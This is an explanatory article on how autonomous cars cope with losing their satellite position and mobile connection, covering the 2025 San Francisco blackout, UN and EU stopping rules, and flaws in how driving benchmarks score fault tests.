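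When a car brakes matters more at a junction. Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s towards a junction 20 metres wide and loses its satellite position 12 metres before the stop line. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it would end up half a metre past the line. If it drives on instead, its rear bumper clears the junction after 37 metres, or 3.7 seconds. With a speed-sensor error of 0.5%, dead reckoning would by then be off by about 0.2 metres along the road.

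The protection level is 5.73 times as large, though, and it passes the 0.29-metre limit for local streets after only 10 metres. If the software brakes then, the car stops 10.5 metres past the line, in the middle of the junction. A better rule would have the software check where the car will stop before braking, and let the car cross the junction first if the cameras show a clear way out.

### A robot that stopped by rule

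In *Relatively Lazy*, Congram and Barfoot (2021) describe an unplanned failure in which a robot stopped because of its own uncertainty. They drove the large wheeled robot by hand once along a 350-metre path at the University of Toronto, then had it repeat the path on its own ten times, the last few after dark. A 120-metre stretch of the path ran through a dome with no satellite reception.

The robot could correct its position with GNSS or by matching its camera images to those from the first drive. Between corrections, it used visual odometry to estimate its motion from one image to the next, which required headlights at night.

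The robot completed nine runs. On the tenth, its headlights failed about 240 metres along the path. It probably had no satellite fix at that point, because the dome ended at about 220 metres and the robot typically drove another 30 metres before regaining one. Visual odometry failed in the dark, which left only a prediction based on the robot's previous motion. The uncertainty of the position estimate rose past a fixed threshold, and the robot stopped.

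A simple model shows why the uncertainty rises so much faster once the odometry is gone. For each metre driven without a correction, the software adds a fixed amount q to the variance of the position:

σ²(after) = σ²(before) + q

Suppose the added standard deviation is 2 cm per metre with visual odometry and 30 cm per metre without it. Starting from a perfect position, the total standard deviation after 25 metres is 10 cm with odometry and 1.5 metres without. With a threshold of half a metre, the robot with odometry could carry on, but the one without it would have to stop within three metres.

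An earlier run shows why the rule has to use the uncertainty and not the estimated error. For about 50 metres around the dome exit, the robot had no corrections from either source, and its estimated distance from the path was smaller than before. Congram and Barfoot explain that this was because the robot had no measurement that could have revealed the error, not because it was following the path any better.

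They call the stop a safe failure, which is fair for a robot on a university path. A car that followed the same rule and stopped on an unlit road with its headlights out would be very hard for other drivers to see.

### What a lost connection takes away

A mobile connection brings a car new routes, map updates, closure reports and "do not enter" zones. In some cars it also carries GNSS correction data. When the connection drops, the car still has its stored map and route, but neither will change if a road closes.

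Losing the connection also cuts off remote assistance, in which a person looks at the car's data and answers a question or suggests a path while the software on board keeps driving. A car that only receives this kind of advice can keep driving without the link unless it meets a situation for which it needs an answer. Remote driving, in which the person steers, needs the connection at every moment.

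The car must be able to do all the urgent work by itself. It has to detect other road users, steer, brake, estimate its position, deal with a traffic light that has no power, choose a stopping place and let its passengers out. It should also detect when its link to the operations centre is down, for example by exchanging short test messages with the centre. Otherwise, the software can't distinguish a broken link from a busy helper. Waiting may make sense when all helpers are busy, but not when no request can reach them.

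Emergency crews also depend on the connection. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes what the city's firefighters do when a driverless car is in their way. They first try hand signals. If these fail, they speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company's representative can't move the car remotely, the crew may get control of it. Without a connection, the crew can't speak to the company, so they would need a way to release the car at the scene.

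### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis began to stop in the streets. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo (2026) gave its fullest account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the passenger service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the other cases, staff or emergency crews had to fetch the car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 such cases. Waymo notes that the 1,593 stops include some made for other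 reasons, such as congestion.

The filings from Waymo and the city together give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 | Waymo's cars detect the first dark traffic lights |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because its own buildings are losing power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for remote confirmation rise well above normal |
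| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and then meets a stopped Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars |

Three possible causes appear in the accounts: dark traffic lights, overloaded remote help and lost connections.

The dark signals started the trouble, but the cars could usually handle them. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings.

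The cars sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm it was safe to cross, and waited for the answer. Waymo blames most of the delay on the number of these requests. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the company disclosed at a city hearing in March 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

A modest overload is enough to cause long waits. While requests arrive faster than the helpers can answer them,

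backlog = (arrival rate − answer rate) × time

waiting time = backlog / answer rate

Suppose 40 helpers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 80 a minute. If 100 requests a minute arrive for ten minutes, the backlog grows to 200 and a new request waits two and a half minutes. In traffic, a waiting car blocks others, which may then need help too and add to the backlog.

The evidence for lost connections is weaker. Two days after the power cut, a Waymo spokesperson told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (*WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, 2025) that the outage's "impact on local connectivity resulted in some delays to those confirmations". Engineers elsewhere in the industry and the experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) had suspected the same. But Waymo's later blog post and its January filing attribute the delays to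 the volume of requests and don't mention a lost connection.

Overloaded helpers therefore look like the main cause of the long stops after 5 p.m., with poor mobile reception as a possible contributor. The high share of cars that eventually drove on fits this, because a car with no connection couldn't have received an answer, though reception may also have come back. The public figures aren't detailed enough to separate the two causes. For that, Waymo would have to publish when each stopped car sent its request, when the centre received it, when a helper opened it and when the answer reached the car.

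Overload doesn't explain every problem. Waymo says its cars had no notable problems with dark signals in the first hours, but the fire crew found one of the cars in its way at 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests.

### What the stopped cars cost the city

San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. Stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven of them, delaying one bus or tram by 41 minutes. SFMTA considers these figures far too low, because staff had more urgent work than filing reports. It also counts at least four cases where emergency workers moved a car themselves, while Waymo knows of two.

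City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. There was therefore too little human help both for the cars and for the people trying to get them moved.

Stopping is still a defensible choice for a single car. Spencer Penn, a former Waymo product manager, told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that it would have been worse if the cars had kept driving aimlessly and caused damage. But hundreds of cars with the same software will make the same cautious choice on the same evening. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who founded iRobot, said in the same article that drivers go around one stalled Waymo, but several in a row look dangerous.

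Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout so that its cars there ask for fewer confirmations. The marking deals with overload but depends on the connection. If the mobile network failed before the marking reached a car, the car might still ask for confirmation when nobody could answer. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, pointed out more generally that the cars couldn't receive remote assistance without a wireless link. One remedy would be to let a car infer the blackout itself, for instance after meeting several dark signals in a row.

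### UN rules on stopping

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while a driver stays in the seat. When the system fails or reaches the limits of what it can handle, it prompts the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" after at least 10 seconds, or immediately if the failure is severe. It switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally in its lane, with the aim of braking no harder than 4 m/s².

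At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car covers 361 metres during those 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking. Its steering therefore has to keep working for more than half a kilometre after the warning. Cameras and dead reckoning can probably guide the car that far without a satellite position, but if it loses the camera that shows the lane lines, it needs a second way to stay in its lane.

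Draft UN Regulation No. 185 covers automated driving systems in general, including cars with no driver. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved it in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but it is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted after that unless more than a fifth of them object.

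The draft regulation calls the final state a "mitigated risk condition". It sets out when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where it should end up. *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises guidance proposed for the regulation. Under this guidance, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on and possibly its hazard lights. Examples include stopping in the lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the highway or in the nearest parking space.

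A car that stops in its lane in the middle of a tunnel could therefore meet the condition, although stopping there may conflict with other parts of the regulation. Manufacturers have to report when a vehicle fails to reach the condition. A proposal of April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), notes that they don't have to report when it reaches the condition in an unsafe place, a term the draft doesn't define. Reports under this rule would leave out the kind of stop that caused trouble in San Francisco.

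The UN drafts also leave much of the testing to the manufacturer. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* describe them as relying more on the company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. This approach suits a fault that can take thousands of forms, but it means that an approved car need not have passed a standard test in which it loses its position and its connection at the same time.

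### European and Californian rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets separate EU rules for approving fully automated vehicles. As adopted, it has the same 4 m/s² braking limit as the lane-keeping regulation, except in a severe failure, and requires the vehicle to stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. This is stricter than allowing a stop in any lane, and harder for a car that has lost its position, since it can't use the map to find the nearest lay-by unless it can work out where it is.

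California's vehicle code requires a self-driving car to alert its operator when the technology fails, and to be able to come to a complete stop if the operator can't take over. The state has long required a two-way communication link between driverless cars and a remote operator. A car that stopped without a working link would meet the stopping requirement but lack the remote help the link is supposed to provide.

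Waymo counted its stops using the Public Utilities Commission's figure of 120 seconds, which is a reporting threshold, not a limit on how long a car may block a road. Waymo at first treated its count as confidential. At the March hearing, the company declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it has for each car.

California also imposes new duties towards emergency services. At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the 30 seconds state law allows for a response with the roughly 50 minutes one city employee had waited. The commission's staff asked Waymo for its procedures on rider safety during operational disruptions, and the company supplied them in May 2026 (CPUC, 2026). The state can also restrict a permit after failures on the road, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving in November.

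San Francisco has asked the state to go further by requiring emergency plans that expand with the size of a company's fleet, and joint exercises with the city to test them. The exercises would take place on the road if a public agency requests it.

### Cutting the position and the link together

A test of this behaviour has to remove the position and the connection at the same time, because each can cover for the loss of the other. A car that loses only its position can ask a remote helper, and one that loses only its connection can usually finish its trip. A tester could drive the same route under five conditions:

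- Everything works.
- The car loses its position but can reach a helper.
- The car loses its connection but keeps its position.
- The car loses both.
- The car loses its position and its request gets through, but nobody answers for ten minutes.

The last condition simulates the overload in San Francisco. Comparing it with the loss of both shows whether the car waits indefinitely for a reply or eventually does something useful on its own.

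Where the fault starts matters as much as the fault itself. The tester could start it in the middle of a tunnel, 12 metres before a junction, just before a motorway exit, and on a straight road with a lay-by 300 metres ahead. On a closed track, a foam target can stand in for the traffic behind the car. Simulation is safer for the tunnel runs, but the simulator needs to keep running while the car waits for an answer to its request for help.

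In each run, the tester should record four things.

**Time to detection** is the time between cutting the position data or the connection and the car's software reporting the fault. Testers measure it separately for each. At 20 m/s, a car with a two-second delay drives 40 metres using a position that the software still treats as good.

Testers should record speed continuously, because two cars can stop at the same place after braking very differently. They should also record the speed of the traffic behind, since a lorry doing 25 m/s closes a 100-metre gap to a car that has slowed to 10 m/s in under seven seconds.

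The tester must use an independent reference, such as surveyed marks on the road, to measure where the car stopped, because the car's own position estimate has failed. The tester also notes whether the car stopped in a lane, in a junction or on the shoulder, and whether it could have reached a better place.

**Obstruction** is the number of lanes blocked and the time until they are clear. Even a car that stops neatly within its lane can do badly on this measure. If the lane carries 600 vehicles an hour and the car blocks it for ten minutes, about 100 vehicles arrive behind it.

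A test with one car can't reproduce the queue for helpers, so at least some runs need many cars at once, real or simulated, and a realistic number of people to answer them. These runs should include a call to the emergency hotline while the helpers are busy.

The tester should also restore the position and the link at different times, in both orders. If the link returns first, the helper may see the car at the wrong place on the map and give advice for a different street. If the satellite position returns first, it may be wrong, as is common near tunnel exits, and the car may drive off again with nobody able to intervene.

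## How such tests are scored, and how well they predict driving on real roads

Suppose three cars reach a barrier that closes the street 40% of the way along a test route. The first car stops and stays there. The second hits the barrier, pushes through and drives to the destination. The third takes a legal detour and also arrives. CARLA's Driving Score ranks the second car highest, although most people would rank it last and the third car first.

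### Hitting the barrier for 65 points

Under the older CARLA rules, which Bench2Drive uses, one collision with a static object multiplies the score by 0.65. The current CARLA formula multiplies it by 1/1.60, or 0.625. A newer benchmark, *DriveHierarchy* (2026), uses a much harsher factor of 0.3. It also multiplies the score by 0.7 if a car stays blocked until time runs out.

| What the car does | CARLA, older rules | CARLA, current rules | *DriveHierarchy* |
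|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the barrier | 40 | 40 | 28 |
| Hits the barrier and finishes | 65 | 62.5 | 30 |
| Takes a legal detour and finishes | about 40 | about 40 | up to 100 |

These figures leave out penalties for slow driving. The detour scores so badly in CARLA because a car may not go more than 30 metres from the assigned route. *DriveHierarchy* gives full route credit to any car that reaches the destination, so the detour could score 100 there if the run is allowed to continue. Even so, stopping at the barrier scores slightly less than hitting it.

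Under CARLA's older rules, a car that stops at the closure scores higher than one that hits the barrier only if the closure is more than 65% of the way along the route. Bench2Drive's success rate doesn't correct this, because it counts all three cars as failures. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that the success rate doesn't reflect how severe a failure is.

On long routes, the older formula can also reward stopping when the road is open. Suppose an agent would hit four static objects, evenly spread, on a full route. If it stops after a fraction x of the route, its score is about

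100 · x · 0.65^(4x)

This is highest at x = 0.58, where the agent scores 21, compared with 18 for finishing the route. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) worked out when stopping early raises the score and proposed a normalised score to prevent this. According to *SimLingo* (2025), the problem doesn't arise on Bench2Drive's short routes. CARLA's current formula removes it on long routes too, since the same agent would score 24 for stopping at that point and 29 for finishing. But the current formula doesn't solve the problem with the barrier.

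### When the benchmark's controller does the steering

The Driving Score can also credit a model for steering it didn't do. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with Bench2Drive's default controller, the program that converts a model's planned path into steering.

The controller calculates one steering angle towards a point about four metres along the model's path and another towards the next point on the route. It uses the route angle when that angle is smaller or when the tracking error is large. This rule is meant to steady the car on straight roads and help with sudden turns. But in some scenarios it replaced the model's own steering in more than half of all frames.

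Aghajanzadeh and colleagues turned this rule off and ran UniAD and VAD again on Dev10, a set of ten Bench2Drive routes. They then corrected the placement of the route points. For comparison, they ran a program that uses no sensors, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers towards the next route point.

| Driving Score on Dev10 | Default | Model does its own steering | Route points also corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
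| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 | 26.06 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 | 59.32 |
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.57 | – | – |

UniAD's success rate fell from 30% to zero when it had to steer for itself, while VAD's stayed at 30%. Under the default rules, a car with no sensors scored within five points of both, so on these ten routes the score barely distinguishes a system that can drive from one that only follows the route.

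The second correction was needed because the route points in the test differed from those in the training data. In training, the next point was usually about 5 metres ahead of the car. In the test, the median distance was 65 metres for UniAD and 17 metres for VAD, and in 14% of UniAD's frames the point was behind the car. The turn command comes from the same route point, so "turn right" could also arrive at a different place than in training. The test with supposedly correct directions therefore contained something like a navigation fault.

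Ten routes is a small sample, and the effect looks smaller on the full benchmark of 220. With both corrections, UniAD's score on the full benchmark fell from the published 45.81 to 37.58, while VAD's rose from 42.35 to 46.18. The corrections seem to reverse the two models' order, but UniAD lost 8 points, compared with 27 on the ten routes. The corrected scores come from new runs, so part of each difference may be chance. The steering problem affects only models that use the default controller, as two of the eight in this study did.

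The controller makes tests with a false route much harder to interpret. A model might plan a path round a barrier while the false route point lies straight ahead behind it. Because the route angle is then smaller, the controller may follow it and steer the car into the barrier, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the model had followed the false route. With a correct route, steering by the smaller angle can correct the car's course when the model has planned a wrong path.

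Aghajanzadeh and colleagues recommend using a controller that never replaces the model's steering, and spacing route points as they were in training. They also want results that developers have already published with the default controller to be accompanied by the score without the rule that replaces the model's steering.

They also found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measures how long a car stands still. It divides a drive into one-second pieces and counts those in which acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) all stay within limits. A stationary car always passes, but a moving car rarely did, because the program was written for 10 measurements a second when CARLA supplies 20, and it compared angles in degrees with limits in radians. Across eight models, the correlation between comfort and time spent stationary was 0.97. Correcting the program's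 errors reduced it to 0.66, and scoring comfort by distance driven reduced it to 0.06. Under the original measure, a car that stopped moving after losing its position would have received a high comfort score.

### What to report in place of one score

A single score combines whether the car drove safely with whether it arrived. *DriveHierarchy* stores its route, safety and efficiency terms separately, along with a list of events, so readers can at least see why a car lost points. Tests that introduce faults, such as lost GPS, need a few more measures.

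| Measure | How to report it |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Number per 100 injected faults, by type |
| End of the trip | Arrived legally, stopped safely, or neither |
| Detection | Share of faults detected, and the delay for those |
| Degraded driving | Seconds and metres driven with the position error above the alert limit |
| Recovery | Time from the end of the fault until the error stays below the limit |
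| False alarms | Refusals or stops per 1,000 correct commands |

Unsafe acts should include entering a closed lane, even if the vehicle hits nothing. Dividing the number of unsafe acts by the number of faults, rather than by distance, prevents a long stretch of ordinary road from hiding a dangerous response.

Detection delay is misleading without the share of faults detected, because a system that detects only one fault in ten, but does so within 0.1 seconds, has an excellent average delay. Degraded driving should be measured in both time and distance. A car moving at 2 m/s for 30 seconds covers 60 metres with a bad position, while one moving at 20 m/s covers 200 metres in 10 seconds. When measuring recovery, the tester should check that the error stays low, since a false satellite fix can follow a good one.

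False alarms matter because most commands are correct. If a car refuses 1% of correct turn commands and a trip has 30 of them, it will refuse at least one on 26% of trips (1 − 0.99³⁰). A developer can usually detect more bad commands by lowering the car's threshold for refusing a command, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

### Measuring how localisation recovers

Fanas Rojas, Kadav and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Resilience Assessment of GPS, IMU, and LiDAR Sensor Fusion*, applied measures from resilience engineering, which studies how systems absorb and recover from disturbances. They first drove a Kia Niro under a highway overpass and past tall buildings in Michigan to see how its GPS receiver behaved. They then imitated both places in the CARLA simulator, removing GPS for 50 metres to represent the overpass and adding random position noise with a standard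 deviation of 1.2 metres for 30 metres to represent the buildings. A Kalman filter combined GPS with motion sensors and lidar.

They simplified each curve of position error over time into three straight lines: a rise, a roughly level stretch, and a return to the normal error of 0.10 metres. Three measures describe the shape. Absorptive capacity (Ab) is high if the error rises only a little, restorative capacity (Res) is high if the return is quick, and adaptive capacity (Ad) is high if the level stretch is a small share of the whole disturbance. The overall resilience is

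Ab + Ad × Res − Ab × Ad × Res

| | Overpass | Tall buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Error at the end of the rise | 0.39 m | 1.37 m |
| Length of the level stretch | 1.7 s | 0.5 s |
| Time to return to normal | 2.8 s | 6.3 s |
| Whole disturbance | 11.9 s | 12.9 s |
| Overall resilience | about 0.40 | 0.16 |

Losing GPS completely did less harm than receiving bad positions. Without GPS, the filter relied on lidar and motion sensors, which were still accurate, but near the buildings it kept giving weight to the noisy GPS. Bad positions also led to a higher average error, and the filter took more than twice as long to recover from them as from the complete loss.

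The combined score is harder to defend. Adaptive capacity was higher near the buildings, and Fanas Rojas and colleagues conclude that the system spent less time disturbed there. But only the level stretch of the disturbance was shorter, and the whole disturbance lasted a second longer. Restorative capacity is based on one divided by the recovery time in seconds, so its value would change if the tester measured in minutes. Zero-centred noise is also easier to handle than real signal reflections, which can push every position to the same side.

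The same three lines give a simpler measure, which is the time spent above the alert limit. With the 0.29-metre limit for local streets, the car spent about 5 seconds above it at the overpass and about 11 seconds near the buildings. A planner can use these figures directly because they show how long the car would be driving on an unreliable position.

### The same faults on a recording and on a moving car

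Testers also need to know whether results from a recording or simulator will hold on a real road. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* compared tests on recordings with tests in a moving car. The researchers collected 72 ways of corrupting sensor data, 41 for cameras and 31 for lidar, and applied them in three stages. They first altered recorded data and measured how the software's output changed. They then replayed recordings on the computers of a Volkswagen Passat to check that the corruption ran fast enough. Finally, they corrupted the live data while the Passat drove itself.

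The test street was a 450-metre public road with three bends, parked cars and no lane markings. Two systems drove the car in turn, at 20 km/h. One was a small end-to-end network that steered from camera images. The other was Autoware Mini, a modular system that detected obstacles with lidar and planned a path around them.

Some of the most detailed simulations of bad weather were too slow for the second stage, which allowed 33 milliseconds to process each camera image and 200 milliseconds for each lidar scan. Two snow models took an average of 22 and 36 seconds per scan. The researchers wrote simpler versions of snow, rain and fog that ran in a few milliseconds, and several of these still made the car fail.

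For the camera system, the error on recordings poorly predicted individual failures. Artificial raindrops produced an average squared steering error of 0.80, yet the car completed the route at the highest severity. A filter that sharpened edges produced an error of only 0.10, but the car hit something after 96% of the route. The average can be small even when single errors are large. On the recording, all but one of the camera faults at some point made the network turn the steering wheel at least a sixth of a turn too far.

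Lidar tests showed a similar mismatch. One way of thinning out the lidar points reduced the system's detections by 26% on average, but the car still finished the route. Scattered false points reduced detections by less than 4%, yet the car failed at every severity. During the drives, parked cars briefly disappeared from the list of obstacles and then reappeared. At 20 km/h and five scans a second, the car travels 1.1 metres per scan, so it moves more than three metres during three missed scans in a row. An average detection rate doesn't show when misses occur in a row, a problem the average failure rate also had in Seshan's camera cuts.

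Offline measurements correlated at best moderately with what happened on the road. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the two measures rank the faults in the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Measured on recordings | Measured on the car | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: steering error | Failure rate | 0.56 (0.46 to 0.64) |
| Camera: steering error | Unsteady steering | 0.50 (0.25 to 0.71) |
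| Lidar: lost detections | Failure rate | 0.40 (0.16 to 0.61) |
| Lidar: error in obstacle position | Failure rate | 0.19 (−0.06 to 0.43) |

These correlations may understate the connection because the study reports only one outcome per fault and severity. A car that crashes after 96% of a route might well finish on a second attempt, and such random variation weakens any correlation. The researchers also point out that none of the five worst camera settings on recordings was among the five worst on the road. But with a single run, each setting's failure rate is either 0 or 100%, so many settings tie for worst and the choice of five is partly arbitrary.

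The most encouraging result came from retraining the camera network on a mixture of clean and corrupted images. The retrained network completed all 12 runs in real conditions (a wet road, low sun, raindrops, and mud on the windscreen), while the original network completed one. Retraining also didn't make the network worse in normal conditions, at least on the street where it had trained. Its average distance from the reference path there was 1.02 metres, compared with 1.18 for the original.

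The study did not test wrong position or route information. The Passat's satellite receiver was accurate to about 2 centimetres throughout, and the street had no junctions, so no turn command could be wrong. The method would extend to both faults. The researchers' program intercepts sensor messages, alters them and passes them on, and it could do the same with position messages.

### From one benchmark to another

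Most developers have no test car and compare scores between benchmarks instead. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* collected published results for eight models and found that their rankings by PDMS on NAVSIM and by Driving Score on Bench2Drive were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.83 for the progress term alone, but only 0.45 for the collision term. One reason is that all eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, a range too narrow to separate them well.

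One model, SafeDrive, had the best collision, drivable-area and time-to-collision scores on NAVSIM but came only fifth on Bench2Drive. The paper attributes this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation doesn't fit well, because the paper compares scores from the Bench2Drive protocol, which omits those penalties. SafeDrive may still have lost some points by running out of time. The high correlation is also only between two computer tests on ordinary routes. It includes UniAD's published score, part of which may be due to the controller, and it doesn't cover driving with false directions.

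AutoE2E, an open-source driving model from the Autoware Foundation, shows that a model can do well on recorded drives but fail within seconds when it controls the car. *AutoE2E* (2026) reports that the first version came fourth of eight in a comparison on recorded drives, judged by its error three seconds ahead. In the AlpaSim simulator, it left the road in four of five scenes, between 2.5 and 4.1 seconds after taking control. The developers traced the failure to one of the model's inputs, the car's recent turn rate. In the recordings, this input came from a human driving well, but in the simulator it came from the model's own driving, so a slight turn led the model to plan more turning.

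Better offline measures may predict driving performance more accurately. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) weights errors according to the model's uncertainty. In real driving, a weighted control error tracked the success rate best of the measures compared, but the unweighted version tracked the Driving Score better.

A simulator can miss a failure that happens on the road, or produce one that doesn't happen there. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the first false confidence and the second a false alarm. It reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, most of which tried to reduce it, mainly by making sensor data, scenarios and other road users more realistic. Only 61 reported more than one type of measure, such as sensor accuracy together with driving behaviour or safety. A more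 realistic camera image is therefore seldom enough to show that a car will pass or fail the same tests on a road as in simulation.

Simulated tests of satellite loss are more likely to produce false confidence than false alarms, because programmed outages tend to be cleaner than real ones. Tests of closed roads can produce false alarms as well, for instance if an agent fails because the simulator's cones don't look like real ones.

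### Too many combinations to test

Even with a perfect simulator, testers would have to choose which faults to try. For example, ten kinds of fault, three severities, four places on the route and three kinds of weather make 360 tests with one fault each. With two different faults in a row, each at its own severity, there are 9,720 tests. Running each of these 9,720 tests ten times to allow for chance, at one minute per run, would take 1,620 hours of simulated driving. This is feasible on many computers at once, but impossible on a test track.

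Testers can avoid most of this work with pairwise testing, which chooses runs so that every pair of settings appears at least once. In the single-fault example, about 40 runs would be enough instead of 360. But pairwise testing may miss a failure that needs three conditions together. For example, a car might handle a lost position at a junction and a lost position in fog, but fail when it loses its position at a junction in fog.

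Real faults also don't occur independently. Suppose a car has no satellite signal for 1% of its driving time and no mobile connection for another 1%. If the two losses were unrelated, they would coincide 0.01% of the time. If both happened only in the same tunnels, they would coincide 1% of the time. The San Francisco power cut likewise caused several faults in one afternoon. A tester who picks combinations at random will spend most runs on faults that rarely coincide. The tester can instead use logs from real drives to find which faults coincide and in what order, and weight the runs accordingly.

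Many new models are not tested with wrong routes. *AutoE2E* is unusual in stating that "robustness to route errors is not measured". The routes in its test data were made by matching each recorded drive to the map afterwards, so they always follow the lanes the driver took. The model has never been given a route that leads into a closed street.

The developers checked that the network retains information about the route, and it could redraw the route almost perfectly. Yet the car's planned position stayed within the 3.5-metre-wide route corridor only 40 to 42% of the time. They also tested the model with cameras alone, but on different scenes, so the result can't show how much the missing map and route mattered.

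A first test of false routes would take little work. AutoE2E receives its route as a top-down grid that marks the lanes to follow. A tester could shift those lanes sideways, lead them into a closed street or replace them with another legal turn, then compare the paths the model plans for the same scenes. The model drifts off the road in closed loop even with a correct route, so its developers would have to fix that before anyone could measure how it drives with a false one.
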